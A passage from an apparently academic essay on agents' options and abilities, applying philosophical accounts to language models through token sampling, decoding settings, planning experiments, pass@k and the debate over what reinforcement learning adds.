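Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek whether or not she would get across. On this view, the professor's best option is to decline, because she believes that she will not write the article if she makes any decision that involves accepting. This holds even if she can decide to accept and write, since that decision would have a low expected utility. She may not even be able to make it. On a view Hedden takes from Michael Bratman, a person can decide to do anything unless she believes the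 decision would fail. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum if you decide now that you will later drink a toxin that would make you briefly ill. You get the money whether or not you drink it. It seems you can't make that decision, because you know you would change your mind when the time came.

*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) argues that Hedden's first and third conditions can't both be true. For any person at any moment, there could be a double in exactly the same state of mind whom an unseen bus will hit a microsecond later. The double doesn't have time to do anything, even make a decision, so by the first condition she has no options. By the third condition, the original person has the same options as her double, which means none. The two conditions together therefore imply that nobody ever has any options.

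Hedden considered a related case, in which a demon will strike a person down if she is about to make a certain decision, and he answered that the demands of rationality don't apply to her. Koon replies with a case in which a guardian angel will step in only if a man is about to decide to jump into a woodchipper. The man instead wastes his savings on lottery tickets when he could have invested them. The angel does nothing, and the man is still open to criticism for choosing badly. Koon keeps the condition that an agent must be able to do what is an option for her, but gives up the ideas that her state of mind fixes her options and that she can never be mistaken about what they are. Without those ideas, there is little reason to confine options to the mind, and he sketches a view on which options are complete combinations of basic bodily movements.

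The bus argument seems hard to refute as long as "able" has its ordinary meaning. But Hedden's creek example still shows that an option whose description includes success leaves out the risk of failure, whether options are decisions or movements.

### Acts that some decision would bring about

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) distinguishes two sets of options. One set, the agent's objective options, contains all the acts that some available decision would bring about. A decision is available if some possible change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. This is the published successor to the definition in Jaster's book, which came from an earlier manuscript and referred to a change in the agent's intentions.

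The objective list can include things the agent doesn't know about. Suppose you have a blueberry and a poisonous berry in front of you and can't tell them apart. Eating the blueberry is one of your objective options because some decision would bring it about. Winning the prize is one of Lizzie's for the same reason. But if you used "eating the blueberry" to work out what to do, the calculation would leave out the risk of poison, just as "fording the creek" leaves out the risk of drowning. The calculation should therefore use the subjective list, which must describe each act without assuming anything you are unsure of.

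Schwarz thinks that Hedden's decisions are nearly the right thing for this second list, but that ordinary descriptions of them are too coarse. He borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of the rifle. In doing so, the marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding his joints. He doesn't think of them in those terms, and "he decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them equally well. Yet which way he points the rifle is up to him, and his goals and information explain it. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact setting of his joints, he would not be irrational if he failed to win it, because he doesn't know which of his choices produces that setting. Schwarz therefore gives each inner state that controls action a label that describes nothing in the model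 of the agent, and the agent learns from experience what tends to follow when he chooses it.

The marksman example shows that a person may choose among finer options than she can describe. A list of only the options someone consciously considers would leave out most of what a skilled person controls.

### The man with the phobia

These views disagree about Lehrer's example of a man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet. Mandelkern and colleagues deny that taking a sweet is one of his options, while Jaster reports that the definition in Schwarz's manuscript implies that it is. But under the published definition, the man has this option only if wanting a sweet is a "possible" change in his desires. Schwarz explicitly leaves open whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible change for someone with a severe fear of spiders.

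Hedden doesn't discuss phobias, and what his view implies about the man depends on which decisions a person can make. By Bratman's rule, the man can decide to take a sweet despite his phobia, unless he believes that the decision would fail. But Hedden also mentions a view on which desires matter. Someone might be so averse to deciding to commit a murder that she can't, even though she believes she would carry it out if she decided to. On that view, the man's aversion could likewise make him unable to decide to take a sweet. Hedden doesn't choose between the two views, since either would fit his three conditions.

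Schwarz leaves open which changes in someone's desires count as possible. One possible answer is to count a change if ordinary reasons, such as a reward or a request, could bring it about. Someone who merely dislikes red sweets has the option of taking one, because she would do so for £50, even though she won't given everything she now wants. Nothing could induce the man with the phobia to take one, so he lacks the option. Holding a person's whole state of mind fixed would erase this difference and turn every preference into an inability. The proposed line will be vague in places, because phobias come in degrees, but it gives the verdict that most people find natural about Lehrer's case.

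### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about anything that someone proposes as an agent's option.

1. Possibility: could the agent do it at that moment?
2. Selection: is there something she could settle on, given ordinary reasons, that would make the difference to whether it happens?
3. Knowledge: does she know enough to select it as a way to the goal in question?
4. Own doing: would it be something that she does, rather than something that merely happens or that someone else does?

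Lifting off into the sky fails the possibility test. Hitting an exact point on the dartboard and, for the man with the phobia, taking a red sweet both pass that test but fail the selection test. Lizzie could choose the seventh button, so winning the prize passes both tests for her, but it fails the knowledge test. If the onlooker presses the button instead, Lizzie may get the prize, but she did not press the button herself.

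Hardly anyone rejects the possibility test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jack Spencer, who argued in 2017 that people are sometimes able to do something that they do in no possible world, and Descartes, who seems to have thought this of God. Both views are about ability, but anyone who holds one of them and defines ability through options must also allow impossible options. Schwarz accepts the test but sets some troubling cases aside. For example, if a demon would stop you from deciding to turn left, and you don't know this, a good description of your choice still seems to include turning left.

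Maier rejects the selection test because his Performance Principle implies that even a lucky bullseye was an option. Mandelkern and colleagues apply something like the test when they consider an action beforehand, but mostly drop it when they consider one afterward. The test is worth keeping in both cases. If one lucky success proved that the agent had the option, being able to do something on a given occasion would amount to little more than having done it.

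The knowledge test has more opponents. Maier allows that an agent may have options she never knows about, Koon denies that agents always know their options, and Schwarz's objective list doesn't depend on the agent's knowledge at all. Mandelkern and colleagues apply the test in full only on the subjective reading. Hedden instead requires the agent to believe that she can do the thing, and Lizzie believes this about every button. Her case suggests that the knowledge test is less about which actions are open to her than about what she can use them for. An action that passes the other three tests and fails this one is still an option, but it doesn't give the agent the ability to reach the goal on purpose.

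The test of whether something is the agent's own doing gets the least discussion. Mandelkern and colleagues leave open whether "S can do A" requires more than an accidental link between S and the deed, and they suspect that speakers only imply such a link. Lewis once defined options in terms of the propositions an agent can make true at will. Schwarz's blog post *What are our options?* shows why this is not enough. If I can make it true that I raise my hand, I can also make it true that I raise my hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, because the second half is true whatever I do. But I had no part in Caesar's crossing. Hedden and Koon avoid this problem by counting only decisions or bodily movements as options and treating everything that follows as a result. On their views, winning the prize is never one of Lizzie's options, even if she knows the number of the button, but a result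 that one of her options would bring about.

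## Single tokens as options

A language model writes one token at a time, so single tokens are the obvious candidates for its options. Its scores rank the possible next tokens much as a person might rank their options. Producing a token also resembles one of Lewis's basic actions, because the model doesn't have to produce anything else first.

Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning often describe text generation as a decision process in which each action is a single token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. Each action leads to exactly one new state, which is the old state with the new token added. The model receives a reward only when it produces the token that marks the end.

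Other training methods count something larger than a token as an action. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts token-level reinforcement learning with sequence-level reinforcement learning, in which one action is a complete response, and favors the sequence level for conversations with several turns. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. Engineers choose the one that makes training work, so what a training method calls an "action" is weak evidence about what a model can choose among.

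### Every text becomes possible

The formula that turns scores into probabilities, known as softmax, uses the exponential function, which is greater than zero for every input. However low a token's score, its probability is therefore above zero. As *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out, even unrealistic continuations of a text necessarily get some probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

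P(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(end | all earlier tokens)

A product of positive numbers is positive, so every text that fits the length limit can occur. (A computer may round a very small probability to zero, but that depends on how it stores numbers.)

Suppose that a model can do something whenever some sequence of tokens would amount to doing it and each token is available to the model when its turn comes. The model can then do anything that can be done by writing, such as giving the product of any two four-digit numbers or proving any theorem whose proof is short enough. The invented model can multiply in all five set-ups, regardless of its success rate, which is 2% in one and 98% in another. An untrained model with random weights has the same abilities.

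Harding and Sharadin imagine a generator called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token at random, with equal chances for the whole vocabulary. Suppose someone asks it for 4,817 × 3,962. The answer is 19,084,954. If each digit is one token and the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has a chance of 1 in 10^5 of getting each digit right, and its chance of writing all eight is

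(1/10^5)^8 = 1/10^40

UNIFORM must also draw the end marker to stop there, which makes the chance 1 in 10^45. If a trillion copies of UNIFORM had each made a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them had ever written the eight digits, with or without the end marker, would be about 4%.

Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, since ability requires reliable success. In Schwarz's weak sense of "able", many such claims could be true of it, as they could of his random translator. But every generator that samples from the full vocabulary has the same abilities in that sense, so saying that a model can multiply doesn't distinguish it from any other such generator.

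One could count a text as one of a model's options only if the model is likely enough to produce it. That would exclude UNIFORM's lucky product, but the probability threshold alone would then determine whether the model has an ability. This would be a version of Jaster's success view, which doesn't need options.

A better reply is that a chain of options need not itself be an option. Hedden's professor can accept the invitation, and once she has accepted she can write the article, but she may be unable to settle now that she will do both. On a stricter version of the token view, only the next token is an option, and the model then continues as it normally would. This is closer to the formula of Mandelkern and colleagues, which is about what would happen if the agent tried one of its options. On this version UNIFORM can't multiply, because even if its first digit is right, its chance of getting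 the other seven right is 1 in 10^35.

Under the stricter version, experiments can test whether a trained model has a next token after which it usually gets the answer right. If the invented model began its reply with "First" instead of a digit, it might write out the steps and do far better than 2%.

### How decoding settings limit the texts

Most software doesn't sample from the full vocabulary. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that doing so produces degenerate text, and proposes nucleus sampling instead. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number p, and draws from that group. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number k of top-ranked tokens. Greedy decoding keeps only the top-ranked token.

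In the earlier example, "The dog chased" could continue with "cat" (0.659), "ball" (0.242) or "car" (0.099). Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes "car" and rescales the other two to about 0.73 and 0.27. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 does the same, because "cat" and "ball" add up to 0.901. With p = 0.95 it keeps all three. But if the software first lowers the temperature to 0.5, "cat" and "ball" add up to about 0.98, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 removes "car" too. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes the excluded tokens as "unreachable".

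These settings greatly reduce the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^40 sequences of eight tokens. Top-k sampling with k = 50 leaves about 39 trillion for any given prompt, and greedy decoding leaves one. If a model's abilities consist in the texts open to it, then a model under greedy decoding is able to write only the text it actually writes, and someone who lowers k from 50 to 40 removes some of a model's abilities without changing its weights.

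Greedy decoding can also change the verdict in either direction. Suppose the invented model's 2% on a plain question is its success rate under random sampling. Two different sets of probabilities could produce that rate. The model could give each correct digit of 19,084,954 a probability of 61.3%, since 0.613 multiplied by itself eight times is about 0.02. Each correct digit would then be the most probable one, and greedy decoding would produce the right answer every time. Or the model could give seven of the correct digits a probability of 100% and the other only 2%. Greedy decoding would then never produce the right answer.

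These methods exist to improve the quality of text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token is a genuine possibility in the language the model imitates, but that any such threshold also discards some genuine possibilities. There is therefore no particular reason to think that a cut-off suited to readable prose also separates what a model can do from what it can't.

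### Which tokens change the outcome

At most positions in a text, swapping one token for another makes little difference to how the text turns out. Researchers call the exceptions forking tokens. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for them in answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token position in one answer per question, they forced in every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and had the model finish the text 30 times. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly.

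The experiment covered seven tasks with 30 items each. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change was 0% for tracking coin flips, 27% for school mathematics problems and 63% for joining the last letters of four names. In one answer about an actress, the correct name was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. At that token, the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and after that it almost always named the wrong actress. Other abrupt changes came at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening bracket.

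A cheaper way to look for forks is to measure how uncertain the model is at each position. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and H is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured H for more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. Uncertain positions often held words such as "however", "suppose" or "since", while near-certain ones held word endings and pieces of formulas. When the researchers trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens, it scored 11 points higher on one competition than after training on all of them.

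But a token can have high entropy even when little depends on it. The next token after "The dog chased" has an entropy of about 0.85, above the cut-off that Wang and colleagues used, though nothing important may depend on whether the dog chases a cat or a ball. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's", and recommends testing each suspected fork by swapping the token and continuing the text. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan a solution, and that most of the others vary the phrasing. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), uncertainty over whole sentences identified meaningful branching points better than uncertainty over tokens.

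*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tested sudden jumps in entropy by restarting solutions from them. This produced 0.63 different final answers per restart, about 1.36 times the figure for positions with very small jumps. Jumps therefore help locate forks, but the difference is one of degree.

The choice of a single token can strongly affect whether a model counts as capable. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model working on a problem about a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", the model ranked a comma first and "invited" second or third, and the solution that followed the comma left out the host. When the experimenters weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, "invited" moved up to first place and the model reached the right answer. This is one of three illustrative problems, so it can't show how common such cases are.

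In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect on a larger scale by comparing four models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained versions ranked different tokens first at only about 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained version's top token was nearly always among the untrained version's top five. The researchers then generated text with the untrained version, but used the trained version's token wherever the two differed. This raised the untrained version's accuracy to exactly that of the trained version.

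The exact match follows from the design, because under greedy decoding, replacing every token on which two models disagree produces the second model's own text. The new findings are that so few swaps were enough and that random alternatives from the top twenty did not help. The trained model supplied the tokens that worked. The untrained model needed to find them itself, just as Lizzie needed to find the winning button among a hundred. This counts against saying, on the stricter token view, that the untrained models could already solve these problems because they needed only a few different tokens.

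### Words that a model prepares in advance

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas language models may decide what to say as they go. A person who says "hole" when they mean "hotel" doesn't change the story to fit, but a model might. Forks alone can't establish that models decide as they go, because a model may settle some parts of a text in advance and leave others open.

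Experiments on rhyme directly test whether a model settles on a word in advance. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on Anthropic's 2025 work with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line that ended in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The Anthropic researchers examined its activations, the numbers a model computes at each token on the way to its scores. At the line break before the second line, they found patterns that stood for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time.

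Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 openly available models. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. The second line then usually took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test whether the earlier words in the second line already led towards the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model supply a new final word. This word fitted the new rhyme about as often as words in unaltered poems fitted the original one.

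Other results give weaker evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. The Qwen-3 models they tested met this standard in a short task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", activity representing "accountant" made the model more likely to write "an" than "a", though only the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded consistently. In couplets, changing the model's internal representation of the rhyme often changed the last word, but the altered wording before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. They kept the intervention on during that check, which may have hidden a contribution from the wording.

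Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a model can also hold information about a later word without using it. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected up to 63% of the second lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect because these models still relied on the rhyme word itself. Steering at that word, as Maar and colleagues mostly did, is therefore weaker evidence of planning than their check on the words in between.

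Token probabilities alone could not have shown any of this. A high probability for "an" might come from a representation of "accountant" or from a habit of writing "an" after certain phrases, and distinguishing the two requires an intervention that removes the representation. Where planning does occur, something in the model determines a word several tokens before it appears, and the tokens in between depend on that word. Planning generally increased with model size, so today's leading models, which are much larger than the open models in these experiments, may plan further ahead.

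### Tokens and the four tests

When a model samples from the full vocabulary, every token passes the possibility test at every step. With top-k or nucleus sampling, only the tokens in the retained group pass, and with greedy decoding, only one does.

The selection test is harder to pass. UNIFORM fails it because no request or reward could change what it writes. An ordinary model can often begin its reply with a particular word if someone asks it to, so it can sometimes select a single token. But when a model gives "cat" 66% and "ball" 24%, its weights fix only those probabilities, and the word is drawn at random. The model then doesn't select the word, much as a dart player doesn't select the exact point the dart hits. A rhyme that the model has prepared in advance is a better candidate for something it selects, but that is a feature of a whole line rather than a single token.

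In multiplication, the knowledge test matters most. The digit 1 is the right start only because the product is 19,084,954. A model may be able to write any of the ten digits on request, but that doesn't make it able to multiply if it hasn't worked out enough of the product to pick the right one.

Whether a token is the model's own doing depends partly on where we draw the model's boundary. Harding and Sharadin draw it narrowly, so random sampling happens outside the model. Under greedy decoding, the model's scores fully determine the token, but then no other token was possible. In the experiments on forks, the experimenters inserted the decisive token, and only the continuation came from the model.

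A multiple-choice exam is the most favourable case for counting single tokens as options. The model may answer with just "B", and a change in the question can make it answer "C" instead. A single token can pass all four tests here, but it is also the whole response.

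## Whole responses, and kinds of response, as options

In a multiple-choice exam, a model's whole response may be one token. Most responses are longer, and people usually judge them as wholes. A product is wrong if any digit is wrong, and one false step can invalidate a proof. The complete response is therefore a natural candidate for an option. A model asked "What is 4,638 × 7,291?" would then have one option for every text it could return, and some of those texts give the right product.

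This list is as inclusive as the one built from tokens. Under full sampling every text has some chance of appearing, so even UNIFORM, the generator that draws its tokens at random, has the right product on its list. Researchers usually ask the narrower question of whether a right response appears within a fixed number of attempts.

### At least one success in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is right. If each response has a chance p of being right, it has a chance 1 − p of being wrong. When the software draws the responses independently, the chance that all k are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so

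pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a plain question the invented model has p = 0.02. Its pass@k is 18% with ten responses, 87% with a hundred and 98% with two hundred. It reaches the 90% bar at 114 responses, although neither its weights nor the question has changed.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, whereas a benchmark score is an average over many. Suppose another model also scores 2%, but because it solves the same one problem in fifty every time and never solves the rest. After a thousand attempts per problem it would still score 2%. Only repeated sampling can distinguish this model from the earlier invented model.

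Nobody knows p for a real model, so testers estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious method is to draw n responses, count the c correct ones and use c/n in place of p in the formula. On average, this underestimates pass@k. For example, if a model gets a problem right half the time, its pass@2 is 75%. If a tester draws only two responses, both are wrong a quarter of the time, and the estimate is 0%. Half the time one is right and the estimate is 75%, and in the remaining quarter both are right and the estimate is 100%. These estimates average 62.5%.

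Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a better estimator, which they take from Mark Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on models that write code:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of possible groups of k responses from n, and the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only wrong responses. Since each group is a random sample of k responses, the estimate is correct on average. With the two responses above, the estimate is 0% if both are wrong and 100% otherwise, which averages 75%. A benchmark's score is the mean of these estimates over all its problems.

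### Finding the right response

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k responses is right, but someone who wants the answer to a multiplication problem needs a single number. If she picks one of the invented model's hundred responses at random, it still has only a 2% chance of being right. Learning that at least one of the hundred is right raises that chance only to 2.3%.

She is in much the same position as Lizzie with her hundred buttons. A perfect checker helps her as the onlooker could help Lizzie, by giving the number of the winning button. So the 87% describes the model together with a checker, while the 2% is for the model alone.

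Unlike Lizzie, who can press whichever button she likes, the model doesn't choose which hundred texts it will produce. In this respect it is more like Susie, the child at the dartboard. If Susie hits one bullseye in a thousand throws on average, she has a 63% chance of hitting at least one in her next thousand, but nobody would conclude that she is able to hit the bullseye.

Checkers differ in how much of the task they do themselves. The direct way to check a product is to multiply the numbers again, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the model. Running a program on test cases, however, can be much easier than writing it. A product can also be partly checked by adding up the digits of each number, and repeating this until a single digit remains. This turns 4,638 into 3 and 7,291 into 1, so the right product must reduce to 3 × 1 = 3, as 33,815,658 does. If the invented model's wrong answers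 are spread evenly, one in nine of them will pass this check. For someone who accepts the first response that passes, this small amount of addition raises the chance of being right from 2% to about 16%.

Agreement among the responses can also replace a checker. If no wrong answer occurred twice, any answer that appeared more than once would be right. The right product would appear at least twice among a hundred responses 60% of the time, and among two hundred responses 91% of the time, so a simple vote over two hundred responses would take the invented model past the 90% bar. But errors tend to repeat. If forgetting one particular carry leads to the same wrong product in 5% of responses, that product will usually win the vote, and drawing more responses makes this more likely.

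### Ten thousand attempts in 2024

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured both "coverage", the share of problems with at least one right response, and "precision", how well right responses were picked out.

Repeated sampling raised coverage a great deal. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. But none of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

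Guessing may explain much of Pythia's success at mathematics. The experimenters marked those problems on the final answer alone, and an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts. Guessing a program that passes its tests is much harder, but the tests are also flawed. For 35 of 122 contest problems, solutions that the dataset lists as correct failed the tests.

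Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave to school mathematics problems, to see whether its right answers came from sound reasoning. More than 90% of the solutions were sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely got right. This is good evidence that the model's rare successes were not just luck, but it doesn't show the same for Pythia.

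Over a wide range, coverage often followed a simple curve:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

The constants a and b are negative, so coverage rises towards 100% as k grows. It rises much more slowly than it does for the invented model, which solves each problem with the same probability. Real problems differ widely in difficulty, and after the first few hundred attempts mostly the very hard ones remain unsolved.

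Precision hardly improved. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response, rose from 82.9% with 100 responses to 98.44% with 10,000. The experimenters tried three ways of choosing a final answer: taking the most common one, taking the one rated highest by a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses), and holding a vote weighted by those ratings. The best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so even with 10,000 responses, these methods failed to choose a correct answer for more than half the problems.

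These figures don't directly measure whether a model can recognise its own right answers, because the model doesn't judge its answers in the vote, and the reward model is a different model. The figures also date from 2024, and a stronger model may judge its own work far better. But when right answers are rare, the judge has to reject almost all the wrong ones. Suppose the invented model drew responses until it accepted one, and that it accepted nine in ten of its right answers. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, it could accept no more than about one in 490 of its wrong ones. If it could do this, its success would no longer depend on anyone else's knowledge of the product.

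### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In 2025, pass@k became the main evidence in a dispute about how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model. In RLVR, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. This greatly improves scores, but it could do so by giving the model new abilities or by making it produce correct responses more often when it already produced them occasionally.

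Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before RLVR (base models) and after it on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one response per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 responses per problem.

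An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its responses and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one response per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. But the trained model can't score above 50% however many responses it gives, because it never solves B. The base model overtakes it at 14 responses per problem and reaches 99% at 200. If training had made a right response more likely on every problem, the trained model would have stayed ahead at any number of responses.

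Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that base models succeed at large k by guessing. They read the solutions to school problems that the base model got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, it had produced at least one sound solution. On a harder competition, it had done so for five of six problems, after they set aside one unclear case. These samples are small, but the results on programming, where guessing rarely helps, also suggest that the successes are not just guesses. Yue and colleagues admit that a random generator would find every solution if k were astronomically large, but reply that the base models needed only 128 or 1,024 responses, which is well within practical limits.

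This reply sets the limit by what a tester can afford, which has little to do with the model. If computing became ten times cheaper, more responses would fall within practical limits, and the base model would gain abilities without changing.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites later work on both sides of the dispute. Liu and colleagues argued that longer training does extend the range of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead, while several other groups sided with Yue and colleagues. The paper's own contribution is mathematical and includes a limit on how many times the two pass@k curves can cross.

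Later experiments partly supported both sides. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), researchers took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them throughout training. Some became solvable, but as training went on, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems. The researchers conclude that RLVR adds capacity on problems the base model "cannot reach at all".

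That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Testing the same model again, with no training in between, would make the problem look newly solvable 23% of the time. Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty. They trained only on problems with no successes in eight trial responses, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

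*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a model with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success with a single response kept climbing. The paper describes the early phase as the discovery of new reasoning patterns that had been "dormant" in the model. Patterns that were dormant in the model may not count as new, which is close to what the two sides disagree about.

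Work from the second half of 2026 also reports losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a better average score can hide problems that only the base model solved, and recommends listing those problems. It argues that extending a model's range requires other methods, such as learning from a stronger model's solutions, searching, using tools or following a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum within reinforcement learning itself. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internals and concludes that RLVR changes how likely each output is but doesn't reshape internal representations of arithmetic errors.

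On balance, this evidence suggests that RLVR can bring some new problems within a model's reach, especially early on, but that much of its benefit comes from raising the probability of answers the model could already reach. It is still unclear how far the range of reachable problems can grow with longer training.

Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. Asked a plain multiplication question, the invented model finds the right product 98% of the time if it can give two hundred responses and a perfect checker picks out the correct one. After brief retraining, it gives the right product 95% of the time with one response and no checker. Someone who counts any response the model has a 2% chance of giving as an option will say that the retraining added no ability, while someone who requires reliable success on the first attempt will say that it added the ability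 to multiply. Only the second description helps a user who can't check the answers.

### Kinds of response

The exact wording of a response seldom matters. A user who asks for a proof cares whether the model attempts one, refuses or asks what she means. One could therefore treat these kinds of response as the options. Each kind is a large set of texts, so it is a coarser option than a single text, just as hitting the dartboard is coarser than hitting an exact point on it. If a model refuses a request half the time, and does so in a million equally likely wordings, each wording has a chance of only one in two million. If the options were single texts, refusing would appear only as a million very unlikely options.

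Harding and Sharadin suggest how to measure whether such an action is open to a model. They borrow the idea of practical availability from Mandelkern and colleagues. For a language model that handles only text, Harding and Sharadin propose adding up the probabilities of all the responses that would carry out the action:

availability of A, given input x = Σ P(y | x)

The sum runs over every response y that counts as doing A. The result also depends on the background conditions, such as the sampling method, and on the tester's standard for what counts as doing A. If no text would amount to doing A, as with lifting a box, the availability is zero. Otherwise it is a matter of degree. When the invented model receives a plain question, the availability of giving the right product is 2%, while that of giving some number might be nearly 100%.

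This proposal is easy to apply, at least when a tester can sort responses into kinds, and it doesn't require deciding what a model wants. It also gives the right result for UNIFORM, since hardly any useful action is available to a random generator to a noticeable degree. But it equates a model's options with what the model is likely to do, and for people these can be very different.

### The sentence nobody says

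The odd sentence that Mandelkern and colleagues give Susie, "The world is everything that is the case", is a problem for a theory that measures an option's availability by its probability. On an ordinary afternoon, Susie is less likely to say this sentence than to hit a bullseye if she is playing darts. If probability measured availability, the bullseye would be more available to her than the sentence, but in fact the sentence is more available.

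A language model behaves similarly. If a user types "Good morning", the model has a tiny chance of replying with this sentence and nothing else. If the user asks it to repeat the sentence, the chance is close to 100%.

Harding and Sharadin can reply that availability is always relative to an input. The sentence is available when someone asks for it and almost unavailable when someone says good morning. This reply does distinguish the sentence from the bullseye, because a request makes it very likely that Susie will say the sentence, but no request makes it likely that she will hit the bullseye.

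But Susie doesn't gain an option when someone asks her to speak. She could already have said the sentence a moment earlier, and the request only gave her a reason to. The proposal, however, implies that a model has the option only once the right input arrives. To match Susie's case, it would have to count an action as open to a model if some suitable input would make that action likely. That is a different proposal, and it needs a rule about which inputs are suitable, since an input can also contain the answer.

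### Doing something more often and doing it better

Jaster argues against theories that measure an ability by how often an agent does the thing across all relevant situations. Her first example is a compulsive hand-washer, who washes more often than other people but no better. Her second is hitting a bullseye in a particular bar in Sweden. She is able to hit it, but in nearly all the situations compatible with her muscles and brain she is somewhere else and has no reason to throw a dart, so under these theories her ability would be vanishingly small.

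Jaster argues that someone with a phobia of water is unable to wash her hands because of her psychology. A theory of ability therefore has to allow for psychological facts, so it can't ignore a compulsion to wash hands on the grounds that the compulsion has nothing to do with skill. It must still avoid treating the compulsion as extra ability.

Two models might both get 2% of plain multiplication questions right, while one of them also adds an unrequested multiplication to half of its other replies. Over a day, that model will produce many more correct products, but it is no better at multiplying. Treating availability as relative to an input handles this case well, because when both models receive the same question, the correct product has an availability of 2% for each.

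The reply doesn't help if one model is reluctant. Suppose two other models get 60% of the problems they attempt right, but one always attempts them and the other refuses half the time. For a single input,

P(right) = P(attempt) × P(right | attempt)

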